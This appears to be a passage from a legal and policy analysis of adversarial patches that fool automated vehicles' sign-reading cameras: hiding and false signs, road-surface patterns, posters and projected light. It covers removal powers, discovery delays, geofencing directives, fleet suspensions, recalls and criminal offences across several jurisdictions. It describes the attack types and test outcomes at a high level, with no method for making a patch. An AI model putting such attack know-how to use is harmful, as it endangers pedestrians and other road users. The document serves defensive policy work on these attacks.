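| Sticker on a genuine sign | Road authority may remove it without notice | Road authority may remove it without notice or a finding of danger | Road authority may clean or replace its own sign |
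| Pattern on the carriageway | No notice, if the pattern might be a hazard or pass for an official marking | No notice and no finding of danger | Ban applies, but the no-notice power omits markings; road authority may clean its own road |
| False sign on the verge | No notice | No notice under section 132, or under section 149 if dangerous | No notice; highway patrol may also act |
| Poster on private land | Written notice from the Minister | Written notice if it guides or directs people; otherwise no clear highway power | No notice, if it counts as an unofficial sign or device |
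| Projected light | Written notice if the source is on nearby land | Immediate removal of a dangerous projector on the highway; otherwise doubtful | No notice if it shows a sign or stops drivers recognising one; doubtful for infrared |

In Germany, the police could take provisional measures in all five cases if delay would be dangerous, but they might not recognise the danger.

The law gives road authorities more power to remove patches on public property than those on private land or those made only of light. In the few tests on production cars, false signs worked much better than attacks that hide real signs, and someone could put a false sign on a wall or fence that the road authority does not control. The tests are too few to show that false signs are the greater risk on real roads, but they are a good reason not to write rules only for stickers on stop signs.

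Requiring notice can delay removal substantially. Suppose a letter takes two days to arrive and gives the owner a week to comply. If 50 robotaxis pass each day, as in the earlier example, about 450 could encounter the poster after the authority decides it must be removed. If a crew could remove it on the day of the decision, at most 50 would encounter it.

### When only a camera is confused

Section 132 in England and section 21467 in California let authorities remove a pattern without finding that it is dangerous. Whether a pattern that no driver notices counts as a road hazard does matter for deposited objects in England, for emergency closures, for police powers in Germany, and in South Australia for any object that doesn't resemble an official device.

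Whether staff consider a sign a traffic hazard can also affect how soon they remove it. According to TxDOT's *Sign Removal*, the Texas Department of Transportation may remove any unauthorised sign from state highway land immediately and without notice. Its staff should remove a sign that creates a traffic hazard "as soon as practical", and other signs when their workload permits, after proper notification. If the duty officer doesn't recognise a patterned board as a hazard, it will be handled with the other signs.

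There is a good argument that such a pattern is a hazard. If a car misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian is a road user, and the injury is the same whether a person or a computer misread the sign. Section 149 in England concerns danger to users of the highway and does not require the object to deceive them. South Australia's test, a hazard to traffic, is broader still. The American manual goes further, stating that traffic control devices can be aimed at the operators of vehicles, "including driving automation systems". That sentence is explanatory and creates no duty, but it makes it difficult for an American agency to deny responsibility for whether cameras can read its signs and markings.

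Proving that a pattern is dangerous is difficult, because it endangers people only if vehicles with susceptible software use the road. Most of the stickers in the four-car test had no effect on most of the cars. An inspector can't tell by looking whether a sticker is a computed pattern, street art or an advertisement. Even a specialist would have to test it on the software in question, which is usually secret. An authority therefore needs some evidence to have "reasonable grounds" under section 149, such as a company's report that six of its vehicles in a row failed to detect the sign. South Australia's test is easier to meet, since the authority only has to be satisfied that the object might be a hazard.

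Other provisions depend more clearly on human perception. One ground for a notice in South Australia is that an object might "reasonably be confused" with an official device. Few people surveyed by Ma and colleagues mistook the AI-generated pictures for real signs, so the owner of a wall with such a picture on it could plausibly argue that it does not meet this test. The Minister could then rely on the broader ground that the picture is a hazard to traffic, which section 69 in England does not provide.

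The main treaty on road signs, UNECE's *Convention On Road Signs And Signals* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, could be read broadly. Article 4 requires its members to ban attaching anything to a sign that is unrelated to the sign's purpose, which plainly covers an adversarial sticker, whether or not it confuses anyone. Members must also ban installing any board, notice, marking or device that might be mistaken for an official one, dazzle or dangerously distract road users, or make official signs "less visible or effective". A stop sign that cameras cannot detect is arguably less effective, though the drafters almost certainly did not have cameras in mind.

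The treaty gives road authorities no power of removal and sets no deadline. It also binds only some of the countries discussed here. The United Nations lists 75 parties, including Germany, which ratified it in 1978. The United Kingdom has signed but not ratified it, and the United States and Australia are not on the list.

### The clock starts when somebody notices

Even where an authority has the power to remove a patch "forthwith", the patch can stay in place for months because the authority must first learn that it is there. Passing vehicles are exposed for the time to discovery plus the time to removal, and the law mainly affects the time to removal.

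Routine inspection is a slow way to find a patch. If inspectors pass every T days and recognise a patch with probability p on each visit, the average time to discovery is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a road is inspected every T days and an inspector recognises a patch with probability p, the first inspection comes an average of T/2 days after somebody puts up the patch. Inspectors miss it an average of 1/p − 1 times, and each miss adds T days. With inspections every 28 days, finding a patch takes an average of 14 days if inspectors always recognise it and 266 days if they recognise it one time in ten.

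Reports from the public can be much quicker. If N people pass each day and each has a probability r of reporting the patch, the average wait is 1/(N·r) days. Operators of automated vehicles could be quicker again, because they can compare what their vehicles detect with a map. Four examples show the range, using assumed figures throughout:

| Who notices | Assumptions | Average time to discovery |
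|---|---|---|
| Inspector who always recognises a patch | One visit every 28 days | 14 days |
| Inspector who recognises one in ten | One visit every 28 days | 266 days |
| Passing public | 5,000 people a day, of whom one in 10,000 reports it | 2 days |
| Robotaxi operator | 50 vehicles a day, with an alert after five consecutive failures | 2.4 hours |

The operator's figure assumes that the sign is on the company's map, the patch fools every vehicle and the vehicles pass at regular intervals. It would not apply to a false sign that looks like a real temporary one. Even so, the differences are so large that faster reporting would usually help more than faster crews. Cutting the crew's response from 24 hours to 12 makes little difference if the patch has already been there for two weeks.

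Published standards give little guidance on how quickly authorities must act. Texas ranks removals by urgency but doesn't specify how many hours they may take. Oxfordshire County Council's *Unauthorised signs on the highway* explains why the council removes signs and how to report them, but gives no target time. The American manual recommends physical maintenance to keep signs legible, visible and working properly, but its general chapter on maintenance sets no fixed interval. It does set a deadline of 6 September 2026 for agencies to adopt a method of keeping lane markings reflective enough at night. An inspection for reflectivity could pass a marking that reflects well even if a pattern beside it misleads cameras.

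English road authorities also have a general duty to protect the public's right to use the highway. Worcestershire County Council's *Highway Enforcement Legislation* (2025), for example, describes the duty as protection against obstruction. A sticker doesn't obstruct the highway, so the duty is a weak basis for demanding that a council remove one by a particular time.

Oxfordshire takes reports from the public through FixMyStreet, an online service for street problems, and can delegate removal to parish, town or district councils. It says it removes signs to protect pedestrians' safety and convenience, visibility at junctions and drivers' attention. A report that a car's dashboard failed to show a stop sign might well confuse the person reading it. A useful report would identify the sign, describe the car's error and say whether it happened again on a second pass.

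Patterns on the road surface are even less likely to prompt a report, because people are used to seeing unexplained paint there. HAUC(UK)'s *Graffiti! Marking Out On The Highway*, guidance for British utility crews, lists legitimate reasons for spraying marks on roads, such as showing cable routes and areas that need repair. Crews should use as little spray as possible under the guidance and try to remove every trace afterwards. If they did so consistently, leftover marks would be rarer and a strange pattern would stand out more.

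Owners of ordinary cars can easily notice a hidden or false speed limit by comparing the dashboard with the sign, but they are more likely to blame the car. Manufacturers could collect reports of any sign that many of their cars misread and pass its location to the road authority. The authority would then also have the evidence of danger that some of its powers require.

### Before the patch comes down

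If a crew can't remove a patch immediately, the right interim measure depends on the attack. Covering a false sign ends the problem for both people and cars. Covering a genuine stop sign without replacing it would be a mistake, because human drivers can still read it. A clean temporary stop sign nearby is better, since the patch affects only the sign it is attached to. In England, the road authority may put one up under its normal powers, and the police may do so under section 67.

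A screen can also hide a poster on private land. South Australia's notice may require the owner to screen an object instead of removing it, but the authority must still wait for the owner to act. Without entering the land, an authority could put a temporary screen on its own verge, between the poster and the traffic, provided that it did not block drivers' view of the road or of other signs.

Posting an officer at the junction protects human drivers immediately but is less dependable for robotaxis, as the blocked junction in Austin showed. The officer should also cover a false sign or put up a temporary one, so that the signs a vehicle's cameras detect match the officer's gestures.

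Closing the lane keeps vehicles off a pattern on the carriageway while a crew cleans the surface. Cones alone may not keep robotaxis out, given Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, but a works vehicle parked across the lane would add a solid obstacle that lidar and radar can detect. Officials may also want operators to reroute their vehicles, which requires different powers.

Removal can destroy the evidence needed to find out who was responsible and which cars were at risk. Replacing the whole sign is usually better than peeling off the sticker, because it restores a clean sign quickly and keeps the pattern intact. Cleaning destroys paint on the road, so the crew should photograph it first, close up and from a driver's position at several distances. This takes only a few minutes and need not delay an urgent removal.

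The laws differ on what happens to an object after it is removed. South Australia's road authorities may dispose of whatever they remove from the road. In England, an authority that has removed a dangerous object under section 149 may apply to a magistrates' court for a disposal order. An authority that suspects a deliberate attack should keep the object for the police.

The object's effect depends on the vehicle's software, so the object alone will not show what happened. A car that misread the sign may read it correctly in a test next month because its software has been updated. The authority should therefore promptly ask operators and manufacturers to keep their camera footage and a record of the software version each vehicle was running when it passed. Close-up photographs should go only to investigators and the affected companies, since a clear picture of a working pattern could help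 somebody copy it.

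## What the law lets officials order vehicle operators to do

Until a crew removes a patch, officials can protect some vehicles by telling their operators to avoid the road. Since 1 July 2026, when the state's emergency response rules took effect, California has required companies with driverless vehicles to act on such orders within two minutes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) created this duty, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, added detailed regulations in April 2026.

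### How a geofencing directive works

A geofencing directive, or "emergency geofencing message" in the Act, is an official electronic message telling operators to keep vehicles out of an area. The Act lets officials send it by any commonly available means of communication and identify the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary description. An email naming a junction seems to be enough, so a police force would not need special software to write one.

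Officials need to know where to send a directive. When an official tells a company that they want to begin issuing directives, the company has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A police force that first contacts a company after finding a patch could still be waiting for a reply when the crew has finished the repair, so it makes sense to arrange this with every company in advance.

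Dispatchers, peace officers and first responders can issue directives. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines first responders as including police, fire and emergency medical staff. Neither list includes the road authority's staff, who may be the first to suspect a patch. The lists are not exhaustive, so a company could accept a directive from a highway engineer, but the directive would have a stronger legal basis if the engineer asked a police dispatcher to send it.

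The company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area" within two minutes of receiving the directive. The law sets no deadline for the vehicles themselves to leave.

The DMV's original draft (California DMV, 2025) was stricter, barring automated vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the Act, and the DMV agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Under the final rule, the official sets an initial duration and can extend it. For a patch, that means estimating how long the repair will take. If the estimate is too short and nobody extends the duration, robotaxis may return while the patch is still there.

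The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), states that vehicles inside the area must exit and that no others may enter. The regulation's wording supports only a weaker effect, so a company that sent its instruction on time could argue that it had complied even if one of its vehicles drove in afterwards.

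An instruction to leave the area can also cause the error it is meant to prevent, because a robotaxi already approaching the patched sign may have to pass it to get out. The directive should therefore specify which approach to the junction is affected, so that the company can stop or reroute vehicles on it before the junction.

### Would a suspected patch count as an emergency?

The Act defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence demanding immediate action" to prevent or limit harm to life, health, property or essential public services. A patch could meet that definition, depending on what the official knows.

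If a police officer watches two robotaxis run the same stop sign within ten minutes and then finds stickers on it, this should qualify as an emergency, because the failures are sudden and unexpected and the next one could injure somebody. If an inspector finds an odd sticker that may have been there for weeks without any known effect, the case is harder to make, because the sticker is a condition of the sign and not an event. The case would be much stronger if an operator reported that its vehicles were failing to detect the sign.

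The Act doesn't require officials to prove there is an emergency before they send a directive, and it gives companies no procedure for contesting one beforehand. In practice, the official's judgement will probably decide whether a situation counts as an emergency. Sending a directive when in doubt seems reasonable because a diversion usually does little harm. If a needless diversion is a hundredth as harmful as leaving vehicles exposed to a working patch, the same reasoning as for braking at a doubtful sign favours a directive whenever the chance of a working patch exceeds about 1%.

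That argument works for an occasional suspicious sign, but if officials closed a junction to robotaxis for every sticker, anyone with a roll of stickers could disrupt the service without computing an adversarial pattern. Forging a directive would be easier still, since the Act lets officials send directives by ordinary means of communication. Companies need a way to check the sender's identity within the two minutes, and they could agree on one when an official first registers.

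If the evidence does not show an emergency, an official can still ask a company to avoid the junction. In the flooding case, Waymo restricted its vehicles on the same day without an order.

### Counting the vehicles that pass

The number of driverless vehicles that pass a patched sign during a delay is

N = q·t

where q is the number arriving per hour and t is the delay in hours. Suppose 300 vehicles an hour approach a stop sign on a busy city street, and 10% of them are driverless, which gives 30 an hour. For comparison, take a quiet junction with the 50 robotaxis a day used in earlier examples. Suppose also that the officer needs five minutes to explain the problem and have a dispatcher send the directive to every company. All these figures are assumptions, as are the repair times.

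| Time after the officer decides to act | Quiet junction, 50 a day | Busy junction, 30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-minute deadline alone | 0.07 vehicles | 1 vehicle |
| Five minutes to send, plus two minutes | 0.24 vehicles | 3.5 vehicles |
| Repair after 4 hours | 8 vehicles | 120 vehicles |
| Repair after 24 hours | 50 vehicles | 720 vehicles |

The table assumes steady traffic and vehicles that respond as soon as the company instructs them. On those assumptions, a directive that takes seven minutes in total exposes about 3% as many driverless vehicles as a four-hour repair. At the busy junction, most of the exposure occurs while the directive is being sent, so a prepared list of contacts would reduce exposure more than a shorter legal deadline would.

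An average of one vehicle in two minutes does not mean that exactly one will pass. If vehicles arrive at random, the chance that at least one passes in time t is

1 − e^(−q·t)

This is 63% at the busy junction and about 7% at the quiet one. The directive also doesn't help a vehicle already close to the sign, because a car at 35 mph travels about 1.9 km in two minutes.

The count starts only when the officer decides to act. If an operator raises an alert after five consecutive failures, five vehicles have already passed the sign by then. At the busy junction, five vehicles would pass in about ten minutes if all the robotaxis belonged to one company. That company could then reroute its own vehicles without waiting for anyone. A directive is more useful when several companies use the road, since it can protect the vehicles of companies that have not yet noticed the problem.

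Underestimating the repair time could undo much of the directive's benefit. If the official issues a four-hour directive, the repair takes six hours, and nobody extends the directive, another 60 driverless vehicles could pass the unrepaired sign at the busy junction.

### Thirty seconds to reach a person

The Act also requires companies to run a free emergency telephone line whenever their vehicles are on public roads, and to answer calls within 30 seconds. Each vehicle must have a two-way voice device that lets a nearby official reach a remote human operator, also within 30 seconds. That operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

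These requirements address the problem in Austin, where robotaxis stayed at a junction until responders contacted remote assistance. But the 30-second limit applies only to the wait for an answer, and the Act does not specify how soon the vehicle must move afterwards.

The line is useful against a patch mainly because an officer can describe the problem to somebody who can see where the company's vehicles are. Calling is too slow to help a car already approaching the sign, but if a false stop sign has halted a robotaxi in traffic, the officer can have it moved.

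Police and firefighters must also have access to any manual override in the vehicle, and companies must train them to use it. Commercial vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the voice device and override requirements, but not from those on the telephone line and geofencing directives. Driverless trucks should therefore have to obey directives under the Act, even though the matching certification in the California DMV's deployment rules covers only lighter vehicles.

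Federal law could override part of this scheme. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, requirements for vehicle equipment, such as the voice device, may encroach on NHTSA's authority, while geofencing is a rule of the road. The Act is severable, so the geofencing duty could survive even if a court struck down the equipment requirements.

### What happens to a company that does not comply

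The Act sets no fine for ignoring a geofencing directive, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, depending on the circumstances. The DMV cannot renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, voice device and override. This certification requirement does not mention geofencing.

A police officer who sees an automated vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company normally has to pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shortens the limit to 24 hours if the officer marks the notice for priority review because the vehicle's behaviour seemed dangerous. Neither the Act nor the regulation attaches a fine to the notice.

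These notices could help to find patches, although nobody designed them for that. Each one records the time, place and alleged violation. If vehicles from two companies ran the same stop sign, each company might know only about its own violation, but the DMV would have both notices. It can then ask the companies for photographs, video and the software version. This is a slow way to find patches, because the notices can take up to three days, and it works only if an officer sees the violation.

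California added a financial penalty in October 2026. *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Senate Bill 1246 allows local penalties of up to $10,000 when an automated vehicle obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reports the same threshold.

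That threshold excludes many harmful delays. The vehicle that made an ambulance turn round in Austin blocked the road for a little over a minute. The law could apply if a false sign stopped a robotaxi in front of a fire engine and the company failed to move it, but it does not penalise a robotaxi for running a patched stop sign.

### Texas and the federal government

Texas has focused on authorising companies before they operate. Texas DMV's *Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) describes a state authorisation for businesses that carry passengers or goods without a human driver, under a law that took effect in September 2025. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that the new rules require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets.

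A response plan can list whom police officers should call, which would have helped in Austin. It is less useful for dealing with a patch unless it also commits the company to rerouting vehicles promptly, which Austin officials said Waymo had been slow to do.

On 8 July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA gave developers of automated vehicles until the end of the month to present solutions to a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that vehicles had blocked ambulances, driven into emergency scenes and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA specified no penalties.

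It is unclear whether the companies met the deadline. Waymo recalled its vehicles in November over their behaviour at junctions where police direct traffic, so at least part of the problem remained in the autumn.

A federal bill would extend something like California's system to the whole country. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act would require standard emergency protocols and a 24-hour hotline, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). It would also let officials digitally block automated vehicles from active emergency zones or "hazardous areas". If the final text keeps "hazardous areas", that term would probably cover a junction with an adversarial patch more easily than California's definition of an emergency does.

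The bill was still a proposal when San Francisco's leaders endorsed it on 28 July 2026. Waymo supports it, and the city's fire chief said San Francisco already had many of the bill's measures in place. The bill would therefore mainly benefit places without them.

### Restricting or suspending a fleet

A geofencing directive applies to one place. If a patch exploits a weakness in a company's software, copies could appear elsewhere, and regulators may want to restrict the fleet until the company fixes the weakness.

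In California, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, hours, area, road types or weather conditions, or require a test driver in each vehicle. It can do so immediately if there is an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. One patched sign would rarely justify stopping a whole fleet on that ground, but a pattern that reliably moved vehicles out of their lanes on fast roads might justify keeping them off such roads.

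The DMV must give a company 30 days' written notice of a suspension unless there is an imminent hazard or another listed reason for immediate action. If the company asks for a hearing and the DMV hasn't decided the case by the end of the notice period, the DMV must postpone the suspension. An immediate order stays in force while the company challenges it. The company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request.

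The DMV can also order an immediate suspension when the driving software is under an open federal recall, but only for the vehicles the recall covers. This lets it act on a known defect without showing an imminent hazard. It also gives companies some reason to finish a repair before they call it a recall, as Waymo did in the school-bus case.

Britain's system would let the Secretary of State, a government minister, suspend or temporarily change a vehicle's authorisation while still investigating whether there are grounds to do so (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, 2024). One ground is that the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, so running a single patched stop sign could be enough. Another is that the vehicle can no longer drive safely and legally in all the places and circumstances it is authorised for.

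The measure takes effect as soon as the minister issues the notice, unless the notice gives a later date. Because each authorisation specifies where a vehicle may drive itself, the minister could exclude a type of road instead of suspending the vehicle everywhere. These powers are in Part 1 of the Act, which was still not in force on 11 June 2026, according to the official text. Even after Part 1 comes into force, a national minister is unlikely to respond to a local patch as quickly as a police dispatcher would.

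### Recalls and software updates

Federal recall law applies to far more vehicles than permits for driverless fleets do. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must report it to NHTSA and repair the affected vehicles free of charge, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. The law also covers driver-assistance systems. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because of how Autopilot monitored drivers' attention, and sent the correction as an over-the-air update.

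It is less clear whether susceptibility to a patch is a defect. A manufacturer could argue that the person who attached the patch caused the danger. NHTSA could reply that a car should not run a stop sign that any human driver can still read. NHTSA's argument is stronger for an automated driving system, which has no supervising driver. A recall also takes weeks or longer, as Waymo's repairs showed.

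Under a separate California rule for privately owned automated vehicles, manufacturers must provide software updates at least once a year or as necessary for safety, and keep the vehicles' maps current. They must tell owners when an update is available, and must not let the automated driving system operate on public roads until the vehicle has it, though the owner can still drive the car manually.

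United Nations rules cover the manufacturer's procedures. UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to monitor cyberattacks and vulnerabilities and respond within a reasonable time. UN Regulation No. 156 covers how carmakers prepare, check and deliver software updates, and requires them to tell the vehicle's user about the updates. Countries apply these rules when they approve vehicle types for sale, including ordinary cars with driver assistance. The United States doesn't use this approval system.

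It is debatable whether a patch falls under the cybersecurity rule. Regulation No. 155 concerns threats to "electrical or electronic components", and California's definition of cybersecurity uses the same words. A camera is an electronic component, but a patch changes the sign and leaves the camera intact. California's permit rules avoid some of this difficulty by also requiring a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers "artificial intelligence safety". The DMV says this covers risks unique to machine learning, a description that fits adversarial patches. The permit rules do not specifically require companies to test for them.

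### Cars that no directive reaches

California's Act excludes adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and similar driver assistance from its definition of an autonomous vehicle. Its emergency rules are narrower and apply only to companies whose vehicles operate without a human operator inside. The geofencing system therefore does not cover a privately owned car that drives itself on a motorway while its owner sits ready to take over, even though such a car needs a state permit.

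Texas's authorisation, NHTSA's July demand and Mullin's bill also concern automated vehicles. None of these measures gives an official a way to make a private car with driver assistance avoid a junction or disregard a sign. The powers that do reach such cars are much slower:

| Power | How soon it can take effect | Does it reach a private car with driver assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| California geofencing directive | Company must instruct its fleet within two minutes | No |
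| California permit restriction or suspension | At once in listed cases, otherwise after 30 days' notice | No |
| British suspension of authorisation | When the minister issues the notice, once the law is in force | No |
| US federal recall | Weeks or longer for a software correction | Yes |
| UN cybersecurity and update rules | A reasonable time, with no fixed number of days | Yes, where countries apply them |

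A comparable channel for these cars would be technically possible. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, works only on roads that the company has mapped, so a manufacturer can already control where some driver assistance is available. A manufacturer could sensibly use that control to turn off lane centring near a patterned road surface, provided the driver received enough warning to take over. Disabling a car's response to a particular sign might also work, but an error could make the car ignore a genuine sign.

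Authorities can publish a road closure through navigation services, which may reach drivers who have navigation switched on. Those drivers can ignore the suggested route, and the closure notice does not change how their cars read signs.

Many cars could remain unprotected. If 40% of the 300 vehicles an hour at the busy junction have sign-reading cameras and a human driver, 480 of them would pass during a four-hour repair. A geofencing directive would not reduce that number. Many of these cars would not be susceptible to the patch, and most drivers would probably stop for a sign they could see. Only repairing the sign protects the rest.

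## Criminal law on interfering with signs and markings

The person who put up a patch can put up another even after the first is removed or vehicles are rerouted around it. Criminal law can stop them if the police find them and prosecutors can prove an offence. That may be harder than for ordinary sign vandalism, because a patch can look harmless to everyone except the person who computed it.

### Section 22A, element by element

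In England and Wales, the main offence is causing danger to road users, under section 22A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*. It has four elements:

1. The accused caused something to be on or over a road, interfered with a vehicle, or interfered "directly or indirectly" with traffic equipment.
2. They did so intentionally.
3. They had no lawful authority or reasonable cause.
4. It would have been obvious to a reasonable person that doing so was dangerous.

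The *Road Traffic Act 1991* created the offence and set a maximum sentence of seven years. The offence does not require actual damage, which Denver prosecutors found was missing when they declined to charge the man who trapped robotaxis with cones.

Traffic equipment includes anything a road authority has lawfully placed on or near a road, and courts presume the placement was lawful unless someone proves otherwise. A sticker on a stop sign therefore easily meets the first element. The 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission gives defacing traffic signs or white lines as examples of what the section covers. A pattern on bare carriageway also meets the first element, because it is something on a road.

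Someone who projects light, such as an infrared pattern, onto a genuine sign doesn't touch it but arguably interferes with it "indirectly", so section 22A may apply even where the powers to remove things do not.

A poster on a private wall is the hardest case. It is neither on nor over the road and does not affect traffic equipment, so a prosecutor would have to argue that it interferes with passing vehicles. The Law Commissions thought that blocking a vehicle's sensor or confusing its lidar with a laser would count as interference. A court could reasonably decide either way on a poster. Like a laser, it acts on the vehicle through light, but it does not send a beam at the sensor, and the words "directly or indirectly" apply only to traffic equipment.

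The intention element concerns only the act, so somebody who deliberately puts a sticker on a sign meets it even if they never wanted anyone to get hurt.

The exceptions for lawful authority and reasonable cause matter most to researchers. A team has lawful authority if the road authority has given it permission to alter a sign. Otherwise, it would have to argue that its research was a reasonable cause, which is risky on a road open to other traffic. The Law Commissions noted some debate over whether the accused needs only one of these exceptions or both.

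### When only the accused knows the danger

Danger here means danger of injury to anyone on or near the road, or of serious damage to property there. A reasonable person who saw a few stickers on a legible stop sign would probably not consider them dangerous. But the court must also consider any circumstances "shown to have been within the knowledge of the accused".

Suppose two people put identical stickers on two stop signs. The first found the design online and liked it. The second computed it to defeat a sign detector, saw it work in tests, and chose a junction on a robotaxi route. The danger would be obvious to a reasonable person with the second person's knowledge, but not to one with only the first person's. The second person could therefore be guilty under section 22A while the first is not, although the first may still have committed criminal damage.

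The sticker alone will rarely prove the offence. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the accused knew, such as code, test footage or messages about the plan. A confession that the pattern was meant to fool cars would also help, but someone who wrongly believed the pattern worked did not know of any real danger, so prosecutors might have to charge that person with an attempt instead.

The defence could point out that most published attacks fail on production cars. In the four-car test, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack and car never worked. The prosecution could reply that many vehicles pass a sign. At the busy junction in the earlier example, with 300 vehicles an hour, a pattern that made only one vehicle in 200 miss a stop sign would cause a miss about every 40 minutes. Section 22A does not specify how likely an injury has to be, so a court would have to decide whether this risk is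 dangerous enough.

### Why the Law Commissions left infrastructure alone

Section 25 of the same Act makes it an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brakes or other parts of its mechanism. During the Law Commissions' review, some respondents wanted to extend this offence to the infrastructure that automated vehicles rely on, such as networks and beacons. When the Commissions asked for views, 86% saw merit in the idea.

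The Commissions nevertheless rejected it, because almost all such interference is already criminal. Section 22A covers dangerous interference in England and Wales, and the common law covers it in Scotland. Damaging infrastructure is an offence whether or not it endangers anyone, and the Computer Misuse Act 1990 deals with unauthorised access to software. The only conduct not covered is too minor to be criminal damage and not dangerous enough for section 22A. The Commissions gave the example of splashing mud on a road sign, and they did not think the criminal law should cover it.

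This reasoning seems sound for patches, but it leaves some uncertainty about removable ones. Criminal damage can be temporary. The Commissions cite a case in which water-soluble paint on a pavement counted as damage, and another in which spit on a raincoat did not because it was so easy to wipe off. A sticker is closer to the paint if a crew has to scrape it away, and closer to the spit if it peels off cleanly. Projected light leaves nothing to clean. A prosecution over light or an easily removed patch would therefore depend on proving danger under section 22A. The same is true of mud, which could be serious if somebody deliberately used it to hide a stop sign from cars.

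The UK Parliament widened the vehicle-tampering offence so that, since 1 January 2026, a vehicle's "mechanism" has included its self-driving equipment and any software or other electronic information stored in it. This clearly helps in prosecuting someone who alters a car's software. A patch leaves the software intact. A prosecutor could argue that it puts a false sign into the car's memory, but that would stretch the ordinary meaning of tampering.

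### Scotland's common-law route

Section 22A does not apply in Scotland, where prosecutors can use the common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct. The conduct must endanger the public or cause injury. The accused must have acted despite obvious and material dangers, or with utter disregard for the consequences to the public. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused intended to injure anyone.

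The Law Commissions use *MacPhail v Clark* (1983) to show how flexible the offence is. A farmer set fire to a field for a legitimate purpose, and smoke drifted across a road, where one vehicle stopped and another hit it. The court convicted the farmer for failing to act once the smoke reached the road. By analogy, a researcher who put up a test pattern for good reasons could commit the offence by leaving it there after seeing cars react dangerously.

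The Commissions first proposed extending section 22A to Scotland so that the law would be the same across Great Britain. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, initially supported this but later argued that a new statutory offence would complicate prosecutions and add uncertainty. The Commissions agreed and dropped the proposal.

### When somebody dies

If someone dies, manslaughter may be the appropriate charge. In *R v Meeking* (2012), a passenger pulled the handbrake of a moving car and caused a fatal crash. A jury convicted her of unlawful act manslaughter, with the breach of section 22A as the unlawful act, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. Critics objected that section 22A is essentially an offence of negligence, which should not be enough for unlawful act manslaughter. The alternative, gross negligence manslaughter, has uncertain boundaries.

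The Law Commissions therefore recommended an aggravated offence for interference that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone, and 91% of respondents agreed. One respondent objected that it was unfair to punish the same act more severely because the vehicle was automated. The Commissions saw merit in covering conventional vehicles too, but these were outside their terms of reference.

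The UK Parliament enacted the offence in section 54 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which adds a section 22B to the 1988 Act. It carries up to 14 years in prison and requires a chain of three events:

1. Somebody commits the section 22A offence.
2. Their conduct causes an authorised automated vehicle to commit a traffic infraction.
3. That infraction causes death or serious injury.

Section 22B does not extend to Scotland because Scots law already covers such cases, according to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). Existing Scottish offences include culpable homicide.

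The new offence was not yet in force on 11 June 2026. The government plans to implement the Act in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*. The delay makes little practical difference until the Act's authorisation scheme starts.

Section 22B fits hiding attacks better than appearing attacks. A robotaxi that runs a patched stop sign clearly commits a traffic infraction, which the offence requires. If a false stop sign makes it brake on a fast road and the car behind hits it, the robotaxi may not have committed one. The offence also doesn't apply when a patch fools a car with driver assistance, because such a car is not an authorised automated vehicle. In both cases, prosecutors could still use section 22A and, after a death, consider manslaughter.

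A Florida case shows how hard it can be to link a person to a particular sign. In 1996, three teenagers drove through a junction where the stop sign was down and died in a collision with a truck. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter in 1997. They had admitted stealing other signs but denied taking that one, and an appeal court overturned the convictions in 2001. A patch could leave better evidence than a missing sign, because investigators might match the pattern to a file on a suspect's computer. They would also have to show that the pattern caused the crash.

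### Is fooling a camera hacking?

The main US federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* whether the Act covers deceiving a machine without breaking into it. Three of the five researchers had worked on the early stop-sign attacks. In one of their examples, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars misses a sign and injures somebody.

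The most relevant part of the Act makes it an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation. Courts interpret "protected computer" very broadly, and a car's computer would almost certainly qualify. The dispute is over what counts as "transmission" and "damage".

Calo and colleagues plausibly argue that the Act applies because the altered sign sends false information to the car and the result threatens public safety. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court accepted that a radio signal jamming a police and emergency dispatch system was a transmission. If the founder had broken into the competitor's cars and changed their software to cause the same crash, the Act would almost certainly apply.

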